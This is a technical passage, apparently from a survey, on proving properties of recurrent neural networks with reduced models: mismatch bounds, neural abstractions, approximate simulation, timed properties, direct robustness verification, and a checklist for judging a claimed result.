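Bounding w requires no computation for one kind of reduced model. If the network is h(t+1) = tanh(Wh(t) + Bu(t)) and the model replaces tanh with clip in every unit, both versions of a unit receive the same total input from the same state, so each component of w is at most 0.238, however many units there are. But that model has as many variables as the network, and with n units it can have up to 3^n regions. Bounding w for models with fewer regions usually requires a search over states and inputs.

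The simplest tool is interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. To bound 2h − tanh(2h) for h between 0.4 and 0.5, it subtracts the smallest value of tanh(2h), 0.664, from the largest value of 2h, 1. The resulting bound of 0.336 is well above the true maximum of 0.238 because the two extremes occur at different states. Narrower intervals give tighter bounds, 0.284 on the right half and 0.249 on the rightmost eighth.

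Branch and bound uses this improvement by splitting the region into boxes, discarding those whose upper bound on the mismatch is below the target, and splitting the rest again. If it finds a state where the mismatch exceeds the target, it reports that state as a counterexample. The small boxes end up where the mismatch is close to the target, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

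A better local approximation reduces the need for splitting. For h between 0.4 and 0.5, we can replace tanh(2h) with its tangent at h = 0.45 plus an error term. The second derivative is at most 3.08 in absolute value, so the error is at most 0.0039. This gives an upper bound of 0.239 on the mismatch without any splitting.

When both update rules are piecewise linear, a solver can compute the maximum mismatch exactly, apart from rounding. A mixed-integer program represents each rectified unit with a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and maximises the mismatch over all combinations. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for a state at which the mismatch exceeds η, and proves the bound if it shows that none exists. Some SMT solvers accept functions such as tanh directly, but they are slow on large formulas.

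In discrete time, borders between regions cause little difficulty because the rule for each step depends only on where the state is at the start. If a set of possible states lies across a border, the program splits it there and applies a different rule to each part, though the number of parts can multiply at every step. In continuous time, the program must also determine which borders a trajectory can cross, and in which direction. If the model's motion across a border is slower than the disturbance, a trajectory can cross either way, possibly repeatedly.

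### Neural abstractions

Research on verifying differential equations has developed this approach furthest, using neural networks as the simpler models. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, start from a known equation dx/dt = f(x) and train a feedforward network N of rectified units to approximate f on a bounded region. They use the same loop of learner and checker as in the search for bisimulation functions, with an SMT solver checking that |f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε everywhere in the region. Once the check succeeds, the neural abstraction is

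dx/dt = N(x) + d,  |d| ≤ ε.

Every trajectory of the original equation in the region is also a trajectory of this one, by the same choice of disturbance as above.

Here the roles are reversed, because the neural network is the complicated system and the piecewise-linear model is the simple one. The method still applies because the condition is symmetric. But the original definition has no input that both systems share. To preserve a network's response to particular inputs, we would include u as an argument of both f and N.

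Abate and colleagues convert the abstraction into a hybrid automaton, a graph whose nodes each have their own differential equation. Each node corresponds to one combination of active and inactive units, and so to one linear region. Edges represent possible crossings between regions. They add an edge whenever two regions share a corner, which captures every real crossing but may include impossible ones. A network with layers of 10 and 16 units has about 67 million on-off combinations, but only eight of them occurred in the region of interest in their model of a jet engine.

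They tested six systems with one to three variables over one to two units of time, and verified the safety property for all six, taking 19 to 308 seconds each. Flow\*, an established tool that works on the original equations, was faster on two of them, taking 1.3 seconds for the jet engine, where their method took 215. On a third, Flow\*'s error estimates grew too large before it finished. It could not handle the other three, whose rates of change become infinitely steep at some points. A tanh network has no such points, so their method wouldn't have this advantage over Flow\* there.

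*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares piecewise-linear abstractions with ones that are constant within each region and ones built from smooth sigmoid units. One test system was itself a trained neural network, a continuous-time model with two state variables and three hidden layers of tanh units. The table gives averages over ten runs. The error bound is summed over the two variables, and the last column shows how much of the total time was spent computing the reachable states over one unit of time.

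| Type of abstraction | Error bound | Regions | Total time (s) | Reachable states (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | 1.83 | 63 | 70 | 1.6 |
| Piecewise linear | 0.20 | 6 | 18 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoid | 0.20 | 1 | 127 | 77 |

Flow\* took 205 seconds when run directly on the trained network. The piecewise-linear abstraction did best, with about six regions and the same error bound as the sigmoid version. This experiment is the closest of these to explaining a trained recurrent network. However, Edwards and colleagues measured only how long it took to compute the reachable states, not whether the resulting sets were small enough to prove a safety property.

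In another two-variable system with a piecewise-linear abstraction, using a separate error bound for each region reduced the average bound from 0.14 to 0.07. Computing the reachable states succeeded in six out of ten runs instead of three, and certification took only about two seconds longer.

Their largest system had six variables and took 426 seconds on average, mostly for certification. Three further attempts timed out. Only one of the six variables enters its equations nonlinearly, so the system was much easier to approximate than a network with six tanh units would be.

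Certification has since become much faster. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) divides the region into boxes and replaces f in each box with its tangent plus a bounded error, as in the calculation above. A solver for piecewise-linear networks then compares this linear function with N. If the solver finds a violation that disappears for the true f, the program splits the box. It handles each output variable separately and tends to split along the variables that cause the error, so linear parts of the system need few boxes or none.

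On ten systems with up to seven variables, the method certified networks with three layers of 64 units in 0.4 to 95 seconds. The SMT solver dReal, which the earlier work used, exceeded a one-hour limit on eight of the ten. The method also works in discrete time, and if the bound fails in part of a region, it identifies the parts where the bound holds.

In one experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units on the three-variable Lorenz system, and then a smaller one with five layers of 128 units to imitate it. Checking an error bound of 0.6 took 89 hours and more than 3.5 million boxes. One can therefore certify the mismatch between two large update rules when there are few state variables. But the smaller network still had 66,947 parameters, so replacing the larger one with it would save computation but explain little.

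The same check could apply to the networks that Tamura and Tanaka obtain by making rectified units linear and retraining. The parent and reduced networks have the same number of state variables and are both piecewise linear, so a solver could bound the mismatch between them on any bounded region.

### A piecewise-linear neural oscillator

An older example shows how much the choice of pieces matters. Casagrande, Dreossi and Piazza (2012), in *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator*, studied a continuous-time network with one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron:

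dx/dt = −x/τ + tanh(λx) − tanh(λy),
dy/dt = −y/τ + tanh(λx) + tanh(λy).

Here τ sets how slowly activity decays, and λ is the gain. If τλ is greater than 1, the network oscillates.

They first replaced each tanh with the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. This simplification is common in models of gene networks, but here it removes the oscillation. The simplified system has four attractors, which lie on the two axes at distance 2τ from the origin, and each trajectory settles at one of them.

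These attractors lie exactly on the borders between regions. With τ = 3, a trajectory with x and y both positive approaches the point x = 0, y = 6 without reaching the border at x = 0. In the tanh network, the excitatory term tanh(λx) shrinks as x approaches 0, so x crosses the border and the oscillation continues. In the sign model, the corresponding term stays at 1 until x is exactly 0. Even a tiny disturbance lets the sign model's state cross the border and head for the next attractor. The disturbed model can therefore oscillate, but it can also stay where it is, so one can't use it to prove that the network oscillates.

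Casagrande and colleagues distinguish robust hybrid automata, whose unreachable states stay unreachable under a small enough disturbance, from fragile ones, in which some unreachable states become reachable under any disturbance, however small. No algorithm can decide in general which kind an automaton is. The clipped one-unit memory is fragile when the input is exactly −0.5. It keeps its bit without a disturbance, but a steady downward disturbance of any size eventually erases the bit.

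They then replaced tanh with a clipped line of slope λ/α, where α is an adjustable constant, and this version does oscillate in their simulations. Each equation contains two tanh terms, so with α = 1, adding a disturbance of up to 0.477 to each equation would make the model a sound abstraction of the original network. Choosing α = 1.41 would reduce this bound to about 0.225, because the line then lies partly above and partly below the curve.

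A smaller mismatch doesn't always lead to a better proof, though. If we make the same change in the one-unit memory, the model becomes z(t+1) = clip(1.42z(t)) + u(t) + w(t), and the largest disturbance falls from 0.238 to 0.112. But the flat part of the model now begins at 0.705 instead of 0.5, and the proof covers inputs only up to 0.182 instead of 0.261. This property depends on the error near the state where the memory fails, so one should choose the pieces with the property in mind.

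### Finite models without stability

The finite models of Zamani and colleagues follow the same principle, and in them the disturbance comes from rounding. Their construction requires a limit on how fast trajectories separate, and every smooth system with bounded states and inputs has such a limit.

In this construction, the precision depends only on the grid and can be as small as half the grid spacing, however quickly trajectories separate. Faster separation instead gives each grid point more possible successors. For a model of a jet engine, the growth estimate allows the distance between two trajectories to grow by a factor of about 1.4e^(1.5t) in time t. Measuring distance with a more complicated formula that varies with the state reduces the exponent to about 0.65t. A tighter growth estimate can remove transitions that the real system cannot make.

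The last section's grid model of the one-unit memory allows moves to every multiple of 0.1 within 0.15 of the computed successor. It can also accept inputs if we apply each one exactly before rounding. With this model, which has about 25 grid points, we can prove that the memory survives inputs up to 0.21. Proving the same for inputs up to 0.26 takes a spacing of 0.01 and about 250 grid points, whereas the disturbed clipped model needs three regions.

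A search on the finite model can miss a way to steer the real system as required. Zamani and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid removes this limitation if some feedback controller satisfying certain conditions could make the system incrementally stable. One doesn't have to build that controller, but the theorem doesn't give the required grid spacing.

### Cost and false alarms

Adding linear pieces makes the disturbance smaller but leaves more regions to track. A clipped version of an n-unit network can have up to 3ⁿ regions, or 243 for five units. Abate and colleagues note that tools for hybrid automata with linear dynamics are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred regions. Fewer regions may occur in practice, as in the jet engine. But for a network with hundreds of units, the only realistic option is usually to discard variables and accept a larger disturbance.

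A disturbance that is too large causes false alarms, in which the model violates a property that the network satisfies. Under a constant input of −0.264, the one-unit network settles near 0.48 and keeps its bit. The clipped model with a single bound on w can lose the bit at the eighth step if w is −0.238 at every step. That path passes through states close to 0, where the real mismatch is tiny, but the model allows it because the bound on w does not depend on the state.

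One remedy for a false alarm is to split the regions along the path that leads to it. This works when a few regions with loose bounds cause the false alarm. It helps less when small errors accumulate over many steps. In a model of a counter or a continuous attractor, a disturbance of up to 0.001 per step can shift a stored value by 0.5 after 500 steps, even if the network's actual errors alternate in sign and cancel.

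Another remedy is to bound the mismatch over several steps together, so that errors that cancel in the network also cancel in the bound. Mathiesen and colleagues did this for a neural network that predicts the next 50 states of a two-variable system from its starting state. The network's mean squared error on validation data was 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.1 on every predicted value, they certified 99.03 per cent of the starting region in 163 seconds and found 29 counterexamples in the rest. A proof could use such a bound for the certified region and exclude the remaining starting states. For a recurrent network with inputs, the check would also have to cover every input sequence of that length, so each additional step would add one search variable per network input.

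## Transferring a property and checking a claimed result

### Enlarging the unsafe set

If the reduced model simulates the network with precision ε, the network is safe whenever the model cannot reach an enlarged unsafe set, which also contains every output within ε of an unsafe one. Girard, Julius and Pappas (2007) state the test in this form in *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems*.

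For example, the contracting network h(t+1) = 0.5 tanh(h(t)) + u(t), with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, stays within 0.156 of the linear model g(t+1) = 0.5g(t) + u(t) when both start at 0. The model's state never exceeds 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. To prove that the network's output stays below 1.2, we enlarge the unsafe set by 0.156, so that it starts at 1.044 instead of 1.2. The model can't reach 1.044, so the network never reaches 1.2. To prove that the output stays below 1.1, we would need the model to stay below 0.944, but it passes that value under a constant input of 0.5. The test therefore leaves this property undecided, although the property holds because the network never exceeds 0.844.

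We get the same result if we put the error into the model as a disturbance. The largest mismatch is 0.078, so the disturbed model can reach (0.5 + 0.078)/(1 − 0.5) = 1.156, which is the old limit of 1 plus the margin of 0.156. If the disturbed model has precision 0, adding another margin would count the same error twice.

The example also doesn't show that the reduced model is needed. We calculated the gap of 0.156 from the mismatch on the region from −0.844 to 0.844, after showing that the network can't leave that region. That fact alone proves both properties without a reduced model. If we don't use it and measure the mismatch at the model's states instead, the gap is 0.238, and the test can't even prove that the output stays below 1.2. Before using a reduced model, it is therefore worth checking whether the invariant region already proves the property.

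### A test with 100 variables

The earlier linear system with 100 variables and six unstable directions shows how the choice of reduced model affects this test. Girard and Pappas defined the unsafe set as a disc in the output plane.

The six-variable model took less than a second on a 700 MHz Pentium 3, but its reachable outputs overlapped the enlarged disc, so the result was inconclusive. The ten-variable model added the four stable directions that decay most slowly, and it proved safety. Trying the two models in turn would have taken about five seconds, a tenth of the 51 seconds for the direct computation.

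Girard and Pappas point out that the six-variable model might have been enough if the unsafe set had been further away. How large the model needs to be therefore depends on the property as well as the system. The test is weak evidence of how much time one would save on a trained recurrent network, because it used a linear system, for which a bisimulation function is much easier to find.

### Models that switch between rules

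Many reduced models of recurrent networks switch from one linear rule to another when the state crosses a boundary. The model's state can be up to ε away from the network's, so the network may cross a boundary before the model does. If the model then keeps using the old rule, the gap may grow beyond ε.

Girard and colleagues deal with this by enlarging the set of states in which each rule applies and the set in which the model may switch. The enlarged sets overlap, so the model can switch early or late. Their theorem also requires that every starting state has a partner and that the gap after a switch is within the bound for the new rule.

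Their example is a robot that moves in a plane. A controller uses the robot's position to choose one of six velocities, each with speed 0.2. The full system has six continuous variables, while the reduced model has two and moves at exactly the chosen velocity. Measured with a suitable distance, the robot's deviation from the model decays at rate 0.5, and the chosen speed acts as the mismatch, so the precision is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

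Girard and colleagues had to stop their computation of the full system's reachable positions because it did not terminate. They could compute the reachable set exactly for the reduced model, however, and used it with a margin of 0.4 to prove that the robot stays in a ring-shaped area forever. But the robot had a built-in controller that made it follow the reduced model, and a trained network usually has nothing comparable.

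### Timed properties

Claims about recurrent networks often involve timing. For example, one might want to prove that a memory network's output is below −0.7 within two steps of a strong negative pulse and stays there until the next positive pulse. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas showed how to assign a robustness margin to a whole statement, which measures how far a trajectory is from violating it.

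The margin of "y is below c" at a given time is c − y. When two statements are joined by "and", the combined margin is the smaller of the two, and for "or" it is the larger. "Not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the times in question, and "eventually" takes the largest. If the final number is positive, the trajectory satisfies the statement.

Suppose a second trajectory stays within ε of the first. Each basic margin differs between them by at most ε, and taking the minimum or maximum of several margins can't increase that difference. So if every trajectory of the reduced model satisfies the statement with a margin above ε, the network satisfies it too.

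We can apply this to the memory network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) + u(t) and its clipped model, which stay within 0.167 of each other when every input is either at most 0.1 in size or a pulse of size 1.6 to 1.9. From two steps after a negative pulse until a positive pulse arrives, the model's output is at most −0.9. This is below −0.7 by a margin of at least 0.2, which is more than 0.167, so the network's output also stays below −0.7 over that period. The pulse conditions need no margin because both systems receive the same inputs.

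If we instead require the output to be below −0.5 after a single step, the model satisfies this by only 0.1, because its output can be as high as −0.6. The test is inconclusive, although the network's output can't be higher than −0.6 either. Statements that require an exact value have no margin. For example, the clipped model settles at exactly −1 without input, but the network settles at −0.958.

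Binary outputs need extra care. In *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) study a linear model of how opinions change in a group. Each opinion is a number from 0 to 1, but an observer sees only whether it reaches a threshold. They ask whether the model could have produced a given record of these yes-or-no observations, with at most a fraction κ of them wrong at any step.

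Xing and colleagues construct finite models that stay within δ of the original in both opinions and answers. If a finite model fails the test with the tolerance loosened to κ + δ, every original system it represents fails at tolerance κ. If a finite model passes with the tolerance tightened to κ − δ, at least one original system passes at tolerance κ, under further conditions.

Two nearly equal opinions can lie on opposite sides of the threshold and produce different answers. Xing and colleagues therefore assume that at most a fraction δ/2 of the group is ever within √(2δ) of the threshold. This assumption is demanding, since with 40 people (as in one of their simulations) and δ = 0.02, nobody's opinion could ever come within 0.2 of the threshold. The same problem arises when we read a stored bit from the sign of a network's state. We can avoid it by comparing the states before taking the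 sign and proving that the model's state stays more than ε away from zero.

### What to do with an alarm

When the reduced model reaches the enlarged unsafe set, the solver can usually return the starting state and input sequence that led there. Replaying them on the network shows whether the network also violates the property.

In the undecided case from the first example, a constant input of 0.5 takes the linear model to 0.969 at the fifth step, which is above 0.944. The network is then at 0.842, far below 1.1, so this is a false alarm. The path ends at large states, where the linearisation is least accurate, so the model needs to be better there. If we replace the slope of 0.5 with 0.43, the model's state stays below 0.877 and the gap below 0.033. The network's output is therefore at most 0.91, which proves the property.

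A false alarm rules out a violation only for the sequence that was run. If the reduced model has fewer variables than the network, its starting state also corresponds to many network states, and some of them may lead to a real violation. One can search for a real violation by starting from the model's sequence and trying nearby inputs and different values of the discarded coordinates.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) describe this cycle of checking and refining for feedforward networks in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. Their program makes a network smaller by merging neurons with similar ranges of values, and replaces the constants in the next layer with intervals that cover the error. These intervals play the same role as the disturbance in a disturbed reduced model. If an input makes the smaller network violate the property, the program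 tests that input on the original network. If the original satisfies the property on that input, the program refines the smaller network and tries again.

Once the property holds on the smaller network, the program generates one proof that the smaller network covers the behaviour of the original and another that the smaller network has the property. An independent program can check both, which is useful because verification software sometimes has bugs that produce wrong results. Elboher and colleagues expect the proofs to be shorter than a direct proof about the original network, but leave the evaluation to future work.

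Refinement can't always succeed. The one-unit network's output comes arbitrarily close to 0.844, so proving that it stays below 0.85 requires the model's highest output plus the margin to be less than 0.85. The smaller the network's own safety margin, the more accurate the model has to be, until the model is no simpler than the network.

### Verifying the recurrent network directly

Most recent work on verifying recurrent networks analyzes classifiers directly, without a reduced model. It checks whether changing a given input sequence by at most a chosen amount at every time step could change the network's classification. The software treats each time step as another layer, replaces each activation function with upper and lower linear bounds, and calculates the range of possible outputs. Looseness in the bounds carries over from one step to the next, so the ranges often become too wide to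 prove anything.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds by treating the positive and negative cases separately when a unit's total input could be either. A rectified linear unit is then exactly linear in each case, and a tanh unit is closer to linear. Each split can double the number of cases, so they split only the few units they estimate matter most for the answer, starting with the earliest time steps.

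They increased the allowed change in small steps until the ordinary bounds could no longer prove that the answer would stay the same, then tested whether splitting could. The table shows for how many of 50 sequences splitting succeeded, using tanh networks that classified images presented in strips.

| Time steps | 8 | 12 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | 35 | 34 | 21 | 16 |
| 64 units | 30 | 15 | 11 | 4 |

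These numbers count only sequences at the point where the ordinary bounds had just failed, so they aren't overall success rates. But they show that a fixed amount of splitting helps less as sequences get longer. In another experiment, on pen strokes with 45 time steps, splitting rescued 6 of 50 sequences for a network with 64 tanh units. Lin and Hong note that a failure doesn't mean the network's answer can change, and that the number of cases can grow exponentially.

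Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, improve the bounds for LSTMs. An LSTM multiplies the output of a gate by another quantity, so the function to be bounded is a curved surface over two variables. Earlier software chose the plane above this surface and the plane below it separately. Lin and colleagues choose both together, so that the solid between them has a small volume and surface area.

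They tested an LSTM with 32 units on handwritten digits, allowing changes of up to 0.012. When each image was a sequence of four frames, their method verified 83 per cent of the cases, compared with 45 per cent for the earlier software, Prover. With seven frames, the figures fell to 53 and 14 per cent. The success rate rose with more units per layer, reaching 93 per cent for 128 units with four frames, although the time per case increased from 1.8 to 6.2 seconds. Adding more layers of 32 units lowered the success rate from 83 per cent for one layer to 68 per cent for two and 59 per cent for three.

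These methods apply directly to the trained network, without requiring contraction or a reduced model, but they cover only a limited number of steps and inputs close to a given sequence. A relation proved one step at a time covers every allowed input sequence of any length, although proving it can be much harder for a network of 128 units. Direct verification can also cover unlimited time if one finds an invariant region of the network that excludes the unsafe set, as in the one-unit example.

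### When a reduced model is worth the effort

A reduced model is most likely to help when the property covers a long or unlimited time. The work of proving η/(1 − λ) doesn't depend on the number of steps, while direct bounds usually get looser with each step. A reduced model can also help when there are many properties to check, because one proof of the relation serves them all. But the checks must save more time than that proof takes. Mathiesen and colleagues needed 89 hours to certify the mismatch between two large networks. If each direct check took ten minutes, it would take more than 500 properties to make up for that time.

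Another reason to use a reduced model is to get a proof that people can follow. With two or three variables, one can see why an attractor keeps the model's state away from the unsafe set, and which inputs would push the state out of the attractor. But the separate proof that the model matches the network may still involve millions of boxes that only a computer can check.

For a single property over a few steps, direct verification is usually better. A reduced model is of little use if the network's own safety margin is smaller than the precision, or if the only model accurate enough has about as many variables as the network. The hardest cases are non-contracting networks with hundreds of units, for which one may be unable to prove either a useful relation or the property itself. Different methods can also be combined, as when Xiang and Shao directly verified the cases they couldn't decide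 using their compressed networks.

### A checklist for a claimed result

The points below can help a reader judge a claim that a network shares a property of its reduced model. Unless another system is named, the numbers refer to the contracting one-unit network and its linear model with slope 0.5.

1. The mismatch comes from samples. A typical sign is that η is the largest or average error on test trajectories, with no derivation or solver behind it. If the inputs alternate between 0.5 and −0.5, the mismatch along the resulting cycle is about 0.006, which would suggest a precision of 0.012 instead of 0.156. Lin and colleagues face a similar problem when they fit planes to sampled points, since a plane may cut through the surface between them. They therefore check for this and shift the plane if necessary.

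2. Nobody has shown that the region is invariant. The claim gives a mismatch for some range of states, but no argument that the system stays there. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the mismatch is at most 0.019, so the precision would seem to be 0.038. But an input of 0.5 takes the network from 0.5 to 0.731 in one step.

3. The starting states don't match. Look for a value of ε with no statement of which model state belongs to each network state, or for a fitted map between them whose error is missing from the bound. A contracting network forgets such an error, but near a basin boundary, a starting gap of 0.02 can grow to 1.96.

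4. The network receives inputs outside the set that the proof covers. One can detect this by comparing the stated limits with the pulses used in experiments or expected in practice. Under a constant input of 0.6, the gap grows to 0.224, so the bound of 0.156 no longer holds.

5. The simulation goes in the wrong direction. In this case, the investigator starts with the model's trajectories and finds matching ones in the network, then concludes that the network is safe. A model that can only stay at rest would pass this test for any network with the same resting state. A safety proof has to start with the network's trajectories and match each of them in the model.

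6. The precision is no better than the range of the outputs. Here the network's output stays between −0.844 and 0.844 and the model's between −1 and 1, so they can never be more than 1.844 apart. A precision above that would say nothing. In the trial by Donnarumma and colleagues, one bound was 22.76 for outputs that could differ by at most 7.

7. The proof covers only the sampling times of a continuous-time network. The sign is a bound stated for times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, followed by a conclusion about all times. If the gap can change by at most s per unit of time, adding sτ/2 to ε covers the moments in between. The simulation functions of Girard and colleagues need no such correction, because they bound the gap at every instant.

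8. The proof ignores rounding. One sign is that the property holds on the model by a margin no larger than the solver's tolerance. Another is that the proof treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while the network in use stores its state with few digits. If rounding changes the next state by at most ρ, the precision becomes (η + ρ)/(1 − λ). In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, rounding can change a number just below 1 by about 0.002. With λ = 0.99, that alone adds 0.2 to the precision.
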